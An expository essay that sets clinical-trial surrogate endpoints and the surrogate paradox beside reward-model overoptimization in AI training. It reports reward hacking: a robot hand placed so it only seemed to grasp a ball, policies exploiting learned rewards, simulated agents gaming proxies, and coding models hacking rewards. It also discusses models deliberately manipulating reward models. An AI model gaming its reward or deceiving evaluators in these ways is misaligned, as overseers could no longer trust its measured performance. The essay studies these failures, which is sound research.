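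Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding markers that meet his standard, and he cited a trial in which several markers had improved together. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, which reported in 1982, the intervention group did better than the control group on blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease did not appear. Prentice suggested that the benefit of reducing a risk factor may take a long time to appear and may never fully make up for the earlier damage. If so, someone whose cholesterol has just fallen to a healthy level is still at higher risk than someone who always had that level. The same delay would affect all three risk factors, so seeing them improve together couldn't have revealed it.

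### Four causal routes to failure

Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, drew four causal diagrams of how a marker can fail.

| Why the marker fails | Example |
|---|---|
| The marker is not on the causal path of the disease | People with high HDL cholesterol have less heart disease, but raising HDL with dalcetrapib prevented no events |
| The disease has several causes, and the treatment affects only the one that runs through the marker | A drug lowers blood pressure in someone whose heart disease comes mostly from smoking |
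| The treatment works by a path that bypasses the marker | A pill that prevented lung cancer in smokers would not change how much they smoke |
| The treatment has effects unrelated to the disease process | A cancer drug shrinks the tumor but damages the heart |

When a treatment works without changing the marker, developers may abandon it. When the marker is not on the causal path, or covers only one of several causes, they expect too much of the treatment. The unrelated effects in the last row are the most dangerous, because they can make a treatment deadly even when the marker correctly shows the intended effect.

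A second marker on the same causal path as the first would agree with it in every row of the table. Doctors need a heart test to detect that the cancer drug damages the heart, and three more measures of the tumor can't replace it. Someone has to think of testing the heart in advance, which is easier for a familiar class of drug than for a new one.

### A perfect correlation with the wrong sign

In *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, Baker and Kramer (2003) showed that a marker can mislead even if it correlates perfectly with the outcome within each arm of a trial.

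Take a trial in which higher values of both the marker S and the outcome Y are better. In untreated patients Y = S. In treated patients Y = S − 3, because the treatment does some harm that the marker does not register. The treatment also raises S by 2. With three patients in each arm, the results might be:

| | Marker S | Outcome Y |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated, Y = S | 4, 5, 6 (average 5) | 4, 5, 6 (average 5) |
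| Treated, Y = S − 3 | 6, 7, 8 (average 7) | 3, 4, 5 (average 4) |

The correlation between S and Y is exactly 1 in each arm, yet the treatment raises the average marker by 2 and lowers the average outcome by 1. A correlation within one arm describes only how patients on the same treatment differ from one another, so a harm of 3 points to every treated patient doesn't affect it. Comparing patients with equal markers reveals the harm. At a marker of 6, an untreated patient has an outcome of 6 and a treated patient has an outcome of 3. This difference violates the Prentice criterion, but detecting it requires outcome data from treated patients.

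A doctor might also track a second marker, M = 10 × S. Its average rises from 50 to 70, and it correlates perfectly with both S and Y in each arm. The doctor sees both markers improve, but M is only S in different units, so its agreement with S adds no evidence.

A different kind of second marker would help. Suppose the harm comes through a side effect B, which is 0 in untreated patients and 3 in treated ones, so that Y = S − B for every patient. S alone is misleading, but S and B together satisfy the Prentice criterion, because once we know both, knowing whether a patient was treated doesn't help us predict Y. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, build on the idea that several short-term outcomes together may be an adequate surrogate even when none is alone. They combine measures that can be quite different, such as early earnings and employment after job training,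 to estimate effects on long-term outcomes.

This is a reason to watch several metrics, but only if they include the right ones and the analyst knows how to weight them. In the example, marker B gets worse while S and M improve, so an analyst who took a majority vote would overrule B. Fitting a formula to the untreated patients would also go wrong, because B is 0 in all of them and their data can't show what happens when it rises.

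Baker and Kramer gave a realistic reason why the relationship between marker and outcome might differ between trial arms. Most colorectal cancers are thought to develop from adenomas, benign growths in the bowel, and two trials had shown that aspirin reduces adenomas. But only some adenomas are dangerous. If 40 of every 100 untreated people have an adenoma and a tenth of the adenomas are dangerous, 4 people are at risk. If a drug cuts the number with adenomas to 20 but three-tenths of those adenomas are dangerous, 6 people are at risk. The drug has then halved the marker but raised the number of people at risk by half, even though every cancer still begins as an adenoma.

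A trial of finasteride showed a similar pattern, with fewer prostate cancers among men on the drug than among those on placebo, but more high-grade cancers. The warning seems to have been a false alarm, since Goodman and colleagues reported in 2019 that long-term follow-up had found no excess of prostate cancer deaths on finasteride. A closer look at a marker can reveal a reason for concern, but here too it took data on deaths to settle whether the concern was justified.

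### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, gave the name *surrogate paradox* to a combination of three facts. Write S₁ and S₀ for a patient's marker with and without treatment, Y₁ and Y₀ for the outcome with and without treatment, and Y[high] and Y[low] for the outcome if one could set the marker directly. E stands for the average over all patients. The paradox occurs when

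E(S₁ − S₀) > 0

E(Y[high] − Y[low]) > 0

E(Y₁ − Y₀) < 0

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the marker, improving the marker helps patients, and yet the treatment harms them. The second condition is a stronger claim than correlation, so the paradox can occur even when improving the marker causes better outcomes. Later authors often use the term more loosely, for any treatment that improves the marker and worsens the outcome.

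VanderWeele showed in 2013 that the paradox can occur only if at least one of three conditions holds. The treatment may have a harmful direct effect that bypasses the marker, like the loss of 3 points in the example above. Some other factor, such as general health, may influence both the marker and the outcome and so distort the relationship between them. Or the people whose marker the treatment improves may not be the ones whom a better marker would help.

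Finally, a drug without side effects can worsen the average outcome even if it raises the marker on average and a high marker improves the outcome on average. Suppose the drug changes the marker from low to high in 60 of 100 patients, and in those 60 a high marker lowers the outcome by 1 point. In the other 40 the marker stays low, though a high marker would have raised their outcome by 3 points. The drug raises the share of patients with a high marker by 0.6, and the average effect of a high marker across all 100 patients is (40 × 3 − 60 × 1) / 100 = 0.6 points. Yet the drug lowers the average outcome by 0.6 points, because it raises the marker only in the patients whom a high marker harms.

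Chen and colleagues also found that markers satisfying earlier formal criteria could still produce the paradox. Prentice's definition, for instance, concerns whether a treatment has any effect on the outcome, and does not by itself determine the direction of that effect. Statisticians have therefore looked for conditions that address the direction. Wang and Taylor proposed a set in 2002, and Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues list three such conditions in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026). In these three, μ₁(s) and μ₀(s) are the average outcomes of treated and untreated patients whose marker equals s.

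| Condition | In symbols | In a new trial that records only the marker |
|---|---|---|
| In each arm, patients with a higher marker do better | μ₁(s) and μ₀(s) rise with s | Researchers must assume it |
| Treatment shifts the whole distribution of the marker upwards | P(S₁ > s) ≥ P(S₀ > s) for every s | Researchers can test it |
| At the same marker value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones | μ₁(s) ≥ μ₀(s) for every s | Researchers must assume it |

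Splitting the effect of treatment into two parts shows why these conditions are enough:

E(Y₁) − E(Y₀) = [E μ₀(S₁) − E μ₀(S₀)] + E[μ₁(S₁) − μ₀(S₁)]

The first bracket is the benefit the change in the marker would bring if the relationship seen in untreated patients still held. It cannot be negative if the marker's whole distribution shifts upwards and higher values go with better outcomes. The second bracket is the rest of the treatment's effect, which cannot be negative if treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same marker value. A marker provides information about the first bracket only. In the example with S and Y, the brackets are +2 and −3.

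A rise in the average marker is not enough to meet the second condition. Suppose the outcome is 0 when the marker is 0, 10 when it is 5, and 11 when it is 12, so a higher marker is always better but with diminishing returns. If every untreated patient has a marker of 5, the average outcome is 10. If treatment moves half of the patients to 0 and half to 12, the average marker rises to 6 but the average outcome falls to 5.5. A dashboard that reports only average metrics can likewise show an improvement while the average outcome gets worse.

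The condition on patients with equal markers is more lenient than the Prentice criterion because it permits extra benefit and forbids only extra harm. It is still the condition that is hard to defend. It is also stricter than necessary. If treated patients in the example lost 1 point instead of 3, they would violate it but still come out 1 point ahead, so a treatment can fail the conditions without being harmful.

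Researchers now have software for checking all three conditions. In *Empirical Testing of Surrogate Paradox Assumptions*, Hsiao and Parast provide tests that make few assumptions about the shape of the relationship. But Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) point out in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* that the conditions involving the outcome can be tested only in a study that recorded it, and such a study can measure the treatment's effect on the outcome without the marker. Test results from an earlier study apply to a new one only if the relationship has stayed the same.

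*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that a treatment can improve the marker and harm some patients even when the average outcome improves. If 90 patients gain 1 point each and 10 lose 5 points each, the average rises by 0.4. Without further assumptions, most existing criteria do not rule out this individual harm, including those designed to rule out cases where the marker improves but the average outcome worsens.

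### Validation across trials

Researchers can ask whether treatments that improve the marker more also improve the outcome more, rather than whether patients with better markers do better. Each completed trial then supplies one data point, the treatment's effect on the marker paired with its effect on the outcome. Hughes and colleagues credit Buyse and colleagues (2000) with separating the two questions. Buyse and colleagues used R²_indiv to measure the link between marker and outcome in individual patients, and R²_trial to measure the link between treatment effects on the marker and on the outcome across trials.

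A marker can predict how patients will fare even when a treatment's effect on the marker doesn't predict its effect on their outcomes. Breast cancer patients whose tumor disappears completely after drug treatment before surgery tend to do well. But according to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a treatment's effect on how often tumors disappear has not reliably predicted its effect on overall survival or survival without a relapse. Doctors can therefore use a tumor's disappearance to judge a patient's prospects, but not to choose between drugs. Disease-free survival has done better in early HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with high levels of a growth-promoting protein. It was an acceptable surrogate for overall survival both in individual patients and in comparisons of treatment effects.

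Across-trial evidence, such as the *R-Align* comparison of reward models by the policies they produced, is much closer to what a developer needs. With enough trials, researchers can fit a line relating the effect on the marker to the effect on patients' outcomes, then use it to estimate the smallest effect on the marker that predicts any benefit to patients. Burzykowski and Buyse introduced this minimum in 2006 as the *surrogate threshold effect*. A smaller improvement in the marker may not benefit patients at all.

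The main practical difficulty is that the error in relying on a marker varies from trial to trial. Hughes and colleagues measure an effect as the chance that a randomly chosen treated patient does better than a randomly chosen untreated one, so 0.5 means no effect. The error is the outcome's figure minus the marker's. Suppose that in ten trials this error averages 0.01, with a standard error of 0.035, but that the true error varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for the average error runs from −0.07 to 0.09, which looks reassuring, but the interval for the error in the next trial runs from −0.23 to 0.25. If the marker's figure in that trial is 0.65, a sizeable improvement, the outcome's figure could be anywhere from 0.42, which means harm, to 0.90.

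Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend prediction intervals, which cover the likely result of a new trial, alongside confidence intervals for the average. Their method also handles thousands of candidate markers, such as the activity of individual genes after a flu vaccination. It combines the promising ones into a single score, giving more weight to markers that have small errors and behave consistently across trials. They advise choosing the markers on one dataset and evaluating the score on another, because some of the thousands of candidates will look good by luck.

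Even a prediction interval is reliable only for trials like those used to calculate it. For example, five trials of similar drugs might raise the marker by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points and improve the outcome by the same amounts. R²_trial would be 1 and the interval would have zero width. If a drug with a different mechanism raised the marker by 2 points but had a side effect that worsened the outcome by 3 points, the fitted line would predict a 2-point gain, but patients would have a 1-point loss. The earlier trials could not have revealed this problem because none of their drugs had that side effect.

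Baker and Kramer's example is hormone replacement therapy. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, and combined estrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, so many doctors expected it to protect women's hearts. A randomized trial found that it increased cardiac events, presumably through another mechanism, such as making blood more likely to clot. Researchers can reduce this danger by validating a marker on treatments that work in different ways, which is why the records of blood pressure and LDL are so valuable. An AI developer who validated a metric on earlier versions of a model has a similar problem after changing the reward model or the training method, because the change may raise the metric in a way that earlier changes did not.

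ISPOR's *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, a report from a professional society for health economics, finds that about 60% of new US drugs over the past 20 years relied on surrogate endpoints, and that most surrogates lack strong evidence that they predict a real benefit. Relying on them can still be the right decision. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) describes how the FDA first approved the leukemia drug imatinib based on blood and genetic markers, and later studies confirmed that patients lived longer. Waiting for the survival data would have kept an effective drug from people who needed it.

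### Using a marker in a new setting

When a trial records only the marker, evidence of the marker's link to the outcome has to come from earlier research. *Using a Surrogate with Heterogeneous Utility to Test for a Treatment Effect* (2022), which develops a statistical test for such trials, acknowledges that every method of this kind "is going to require some type of strong transportability assumption", meaning that some part of the earlier relationship must also hold in the new trial. Studies from 2025 and 2026 try to measure how much the relationship could change before the conclusion reversed.

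Hsiao, Tian and Parast use one earlier study that recorded both marker and outcome to estimate the average outcome at each marker value in each arm. They then generate several hundred random variations of these two curves, apply each pair to the marker values from the new study, and calculate the resulting treatment effect on the outcome. The *resilience probability* is the share of variations in which the treatment does harm, so a high value is bad despite the name.

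They tried this on two HIV trials that each compared three drugs with two. The earlier trial, with 830 patients in the analysis, recorded both the marker, CD4 immune cell count, and the outcome, the amount of virus in the blood. The new trial, with 352 patients, recorded only CD4 counts. The resilience probability was 0.014, with a standard error of about the same size, so the risk of a paradox appears low.

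That figure depends on two settings the researchers chose, which control how far and how smoothly the curves may move. If both settings are 5 instead of 1.25 and 2, more than 10% of the variations show harm. Nobody can work out the right settings from a single earlier study, so the 0.014 is best read as the result if the chosen settings are right. The outcome in this example is the amount of virus in the blood, which makes it an easier case than the ones that matter most. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, reserve the term "clinically meaningful" for direct measures of how patients feel, function and survive, and the amount of virus is not one of those.

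With many earlier studies, researchers can estimate from the data how much the relationship tends to vary. Hsiao and Parast developed a method that does this and tested it on simulated trials, where they knew the true probability of harm. When they fitted a flexible curve, the estimates were close to the truth, such as 0.757 against a true value of 0.770, and 0.082 against 0.078. When they fitted a straight line in the second case, the estimate was 0.838, so a wrong assumption about the shape of the relationship made a small risk look like a large one. The simulated data also varied in the way the method assumes, and real trials may not vary that way.

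Hsiao and Parast's application to real data is less convincing. They used a schizophrenia dataset and treated each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study, with a short symptom scale as the marker and a longer one as the outcome. The estimated probability was 0.15 for a psychiatrist whose patients showed the paradox and 0.02 for one whose patients didn't. Hsiao and Parast conclude that the method can tell such cases apart, but the standard errors were 0.345 and 0.308, far larger than the difference between the estimates. The paradox may also have arisen by chance, since some psychiatrists had as few as six patients in each arm.

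Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so trial data never fully determine how a treatment's effect on someone's marker relates to its effect on that person's outcome. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach to this problem. It considers a range of relationships that fit the data and looks for the way of using the marker that best predicts individual treatment effects under the least favorable one. Ignoring the marker is always an option and scores zero. If the data are compatible with the marker and the outcome moving in opposite directions, the method gives the marker less weight, or none at all.

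However, the method may discard useful information from a sound marker. Liu, Jiang and colleagues illustrate it with kidney function, using the change over 18 months to stand in for the change over two years. This is a sensible use of a surrogate but an easy test, because the marker is the same measurement taken six months earlier. The method can also apply a result to a new population with a different mix of patients, such as older or sicker ones. This assumes that similar patients would respond to the treatment in the same way in both populations, an assumption that gives no protection when the treatment itself is new.

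## How reward and true quality rise together and then part, 2017 to 2022

A drug trial usually compares one or two fixed doses with a placebo, whereas AI training optimizes a proxy in small steps for as long as the developer chooses. The proxy and the target can therefore improve together for a while before the target gets worse. Researchers noticed isolated cases of this from 2017 onwards, and in 2022 a team at OpenAI measured the whole curve.

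### Early signs

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system that learned its goal from people, who watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to what they wanted. It worked well on many tasks. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. But when the task was to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand, the system learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so that the hand only appeared to be holding the ball.

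Anyone else watching the same video would probably have been fooled too, so adding evaluators would not have helped. The developers instead drew thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

DeepMind (2017), which developed the system with OpenAI, reported a related failure in a ball game. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the agent kept reaching situations that nobody had judged, where the learned reward was too high. It ended up hitting the ball back and forth instead of trying to win the point.

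Three years later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used RLHF with a penalty on KL divergence to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. To test how far they could optimize against a reward model, they trained a range of policies against an early one, varying the strength of the penalty. People then compared the policies' summaries with ones the original posters had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people liked them less and less while the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its scores became "anti-correlated with human preferences".

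A metric that nobody had trained against also stopped predicting people's choices. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. When people compared two summaries from models trained only on examples, ROUGE agreed with their choice about 57% of the time. When both summaries came from the model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance.

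### Four versions of Goodhart's law

This pattern is usually called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that the phrase covers at least four mechanisms. Answer length can illustrate all of them.

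In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the target plus noise. Suppose longer answers tend to contain more useful information, but some are long only because they are wordy. Picking the longest of many answers will yield a better answer on average, but by less than its length suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the proxy beyond the range where anyone checked it. If people compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one, a reward model trained on their choices may score a 2,000-word answer very highly. The relationship between the proxy and true quality may have been curved all along, with too little data to show it, or it may change abruptly at some boundary, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure.

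In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the target are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the target. People who know a subject well may write longer and better answers, but making an ignorant writer write more adds no knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant give an example with two metrics. Students' scores on two tests are correlated, and a teacher trains the students in general test-taking skills. Both scores can then rise, and someone who takes the second test as confirmation of the first will overestimate how much the students have learned.

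*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. A company that pays freelance writers by the word will get padded answers, because the writers understand the payment rule and exploit it. A policy could in principle exploit its reward model in the same way.

Real cases often combine several of these mechanisms, but they have different effects on the target. Noise makes gains smaller than they look, while the other three can also make the target worse. (Studies since 2023 have measured how much length alone adds to the scores of language models.)

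### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring the full curve with human judges would require many judgments at every level of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of the humans. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called it the *gold reward model*, and treated its scores as the truth.

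The policy, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model scored both, and the team recorded the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They set aside 10,000 of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized the policy against each proxy, tracking both scores but not using the gold score in the optimization.

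Gao and colleagues optimized the policy's answers using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters as reinforcement learning does. They ran reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, except in a separate set of runs that tested the penalty.

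To describe how far optimization had gone, they used the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n it follows directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so the divergence grows slowly. It is about 1.6 for n = 12 and 10 for n = 60,000. The formulas for the gold score R use the square root of the divergence, d = √KL:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

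The initial policy has an average score of zero. A larger α means faster gains, and a larger β means the gains fade sooner. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different curves, so the formulas describe the data without explaining them. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, yet it accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

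The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies because β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More data helped too, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even large proxies barely beat chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the smaller one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. The team cautions that this last result may depend heavily on the training settings.

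The curve is smooth only as an average over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" at n = 10, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it picked a muddled sentence about tornadoes, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", which is correct.

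### Where the peak lies

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the score is β times that distance.

Take best-of-n with the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, and suppose that the proxy score simply equals d. (In the experiment the proxy scores did rise roughly in proportion to d.)

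| Answers drawn, n | Distance d, also the proxy score | Gold score | Share of the highest gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 54% |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 75% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 94% |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 93% |

At n = 12, the policy is halfway to the peak in d and already has 75% of its maximum gain. Both scores are still rising, and their correlation is 0.996 when sampled at evenly spaced distances up to that point. Any secondary metric that follows either score will be rising too, so a dashboard with ten such metrics would show all of them improving.

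None of this shows where the peak is. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the gold score at n = 4 would be 0.73 instead of 0.67, a difference a developer could easily overlook. But the peak would move from about 1,400 answers to about 200 billion, so best-of-n would never reach it in practice.

The same problem is more severe in reinforcement learning. Halfway to the peak, the gold score has reached 85% of its maximum, whatever the values of α and β. The peak's location depends exponentially on α/β, so increasing this ratio from 3 to 3.5 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 55 to about 148.

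Gao and colleagues predicted the later part of the curve from the earlier part, but they had gold scores to fit, and their data already covered much of the bend. A developer who has only the proxy and metrics that behave like it can't estimate β.

### Why the curve turns down

It is tempting to blame the decline on noise in the reward model. Gao and colleagues show that ordinary noise can't explain it. Suppose the proxy score is the target plus an independent error, both with normal distributions. The expected target for an answer with proxy score x is then

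average target + (x − average proxy score) × V(target) / (V(target) + V(error))

where V stands for the variance. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy is real. If the error has three times the variance of the target, a quarter is real. The fraction may be small but it is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected target. Noise of this kind makes progress slower than the proxy suggests and never reverses it.

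With more extreme noise, further optimization can undo the gain in quality. Suppose a proxy measures quality perfectly, except that one answer in a thousand gets a huge random bonus whatever its quality. Best-of-10 raises average quality by 1.5 standard deviations and best-of-100 by 2.3. With best-of-1,000 the gain drops to 1.2, because the winner often has a bonus, and with best-of-10,000 it is practically zero. Optimization is then useless, but not harmful, compared with picking an answer at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless case the weak Goodhart's law and the harmful case the strong Goodhart's law. They prove that which one occurs depends on the tail of the error's distribution, or how often very large errors happen.

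In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a similar result for training with a KL penalty. If large errors in the reward are rare enough, loosening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. If large errors are too common, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the initial policy. The reward models they tested seemed to fit the first case, so large errors are unlikely to explain the decline in the gold-reward experiment, though they warn that future sources of reward may behave differently.

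Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from extremal Goodhart. Suppose quality rises by 1 point for every 100 words up to 400 words and then falls at the same rate, while the reward model's score keeps rising by 1 point per 100 words. Lengthening answers from 200 to 400 words raises both by 2 points. Lengthening them further to 1,000 words raises the reward model's score by another 6 points but lowers quality by 6, which leaves the answers worse than they were at 200 words. This happens without any noise, because the reward model is exactly right about answers up to 400 words and optimization moves the policy to longer answers, where the reward model is wrong.

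Some errors cause no decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks all answers correctly, so best-of-n still picks the best answer in the sample. Depending on the error, the target may also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

### Positive correlation in simulated tasks

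Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied reward hacking outside language models. They built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar management and the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable, mostly by giving them larger networks. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents grew more capable. In four of these five, it fell abruptly at a certain network size, so the drop was hard to predict from smaller agents.

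Pan and colleagues wondered whether this happened only because the proxies were bad. They calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 episodes, for agents at the start of training and for agents at their highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower in the trained agents but still high, and reward hacking occurred anyway. As in Baker and Kramer's example of the perfect correlate, the episodes in which a given agent had a higher proxy score also tended to have a higher true reward, while the average true reward fell from one agent to the next.

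Pan and colleagues found only one negative correlation, in the task where cars learned to block an on-ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation between the same two rewards, but they sampled simulated human driving, whereas Pan and colleagues sampled the agents they were training. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared individual moments instead of whole episodes, which may explain part of the difference. The sign of the correlation between two metrics can evidently depend on whose behavior is sampled.

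The correlation between proxy and target still helped predict reward hacking. Pairs with a very high correlation showed none, and pairs with a negative correlation showed the most, so a developer should reject a proxy that correlates poorly with the target.

In the pandemic task, two sensible indicators improved together while the true reward fell. The larger agents imposed restrictions early, before many infections were visible, which kept both the average number of patients in intensive care and the average severity of restrictions low. Someone watching public health and the economy would have been satisfied with both. But the true reward also counted the political cost of restricting people who saw no reason for it, which the proxy left out.

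The blood sugar task is a weaker case of harm. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and Pan and colleagues based the true reward on the expected cost of treatment for a patient with little money. The larger agents reduced the risk but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it avoided. Many doctors would call that a success, so whether the larger agents did worse depends on whether the target is health or treatment cost.

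In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded agents for surviving and flying smoothly but gave smoothness too little weight. During training, the proxy and true rewards first rose together, and then the true reward fell, much as the gold score did in the language model experiment.

### The case for moderate optimization

Optimization can stop before the peak, and the summarization project is good evidence that it works up to that point. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on examples. People also rated the summaries from human-feedback models higher on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Here, several measures improved together because the summaries really were better.

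Stiennon and colleagues had good reasons to believe it. They trained their judges and kept checking that they agreed with the researchers, which they did 77% of the time. They also corrected for length, because the trained models wrote longer summaries. This lowered the preference for their models over the references by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

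OpenAI later explained how it tracks the true objective during optimization, and reported that even best-of-4 clearly improved WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web. In settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of around 10 before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach the same divergence.

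Passing the peak also does less harm than the word "overoptimization" suggests. In the worked example, a developer who draws 60,000 answers instead of 1,400 still gets 93% of the highest possible gain. The gold score falls below its starting level only at d = 5, after about 200 billion answers. But reinforcement learning can cover much greater distances, and Pan and colleagues found abrupt declines, so the fall is not always gradual.

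Developers can also move the peak by collecting new human comparisons as the policy changes and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by dividing a total distance d into k equal rounds. If α and β stay the same in every round, the rounds add up to

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is βd log k more than a single long round would achieve. They did not test this, and they expected it to break down when the rounds become very short.

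The reply is therefore right about optimization, but it does not justify inferring from rising metrics that optimization is working. To stay on the safe side of the peak, a developer needs to know roughly where it is, which requires measuring the target during training or learning from earlier runs that measured it.

### What the gold model leaves out

The gold score measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. The experiment can't detect the further gap that exists in practice between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues cite the robot hand as an example of this second gap, because the human judgments themselves were wrong.

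They also caution that the results may not carry over to real training because there is "substantial correlation" between reward models. The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3 models, so they may well share some preferences that people don't have. An answer that exploits such a preference raises both scores, and the experiment counts it as an improvement. If so, quality as people see it would peak earlier than the gold score. (The same correlation limits what developers gain by averaging several reward models.)

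The experiment also did not cover adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were not capable enough to do this, and they warned that the formulas might fail once models are.

### Tests on newer models

The numbers from 2022 are now mostly of historical interest because models and training methods have changed. But newer experiments have found the same rise and fall in true quality.

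In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions. They used GPT-4o mini to check each answer against a list of criteria, instead of a reward model that gives a single score. Every 20 steps, both this training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded answers to questions from a separate benchmark. With the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

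Yang and colleagues point out that a judge that is merely too strict or too lenient would shift its whole curve up or down, but could not make its curve fall while the other judge's kept rising. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the answers change. When they randomly left out 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, the decline on scientific questions shrank from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18. This made the reward harder to exploit but did not remove the problem.

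Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-reward experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. They wanted to know how the peak depends on the number of comparisons M used to train the proxy. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that

gain in gold score ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

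Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold score, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm of the amount of data limits the gain. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

In their experiments, the highest gold score did grow roughly with the square root of log M, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They suggest setting the allowed divergence in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Developers could then decide when to stop without relying on how the curves look, though they would still need gold scores to find the constant.

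Earlier runs can help too, but one run is not enough. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when detectable reward hacking begins in models that learn to write code. The starting point varied substantially between training recipes and even between repeated runs, and the initial rate of hacking did not determine it. Their simulator learned from a handful of smaller runs and predicted the median starting point for new recipes with an error of about 11%.

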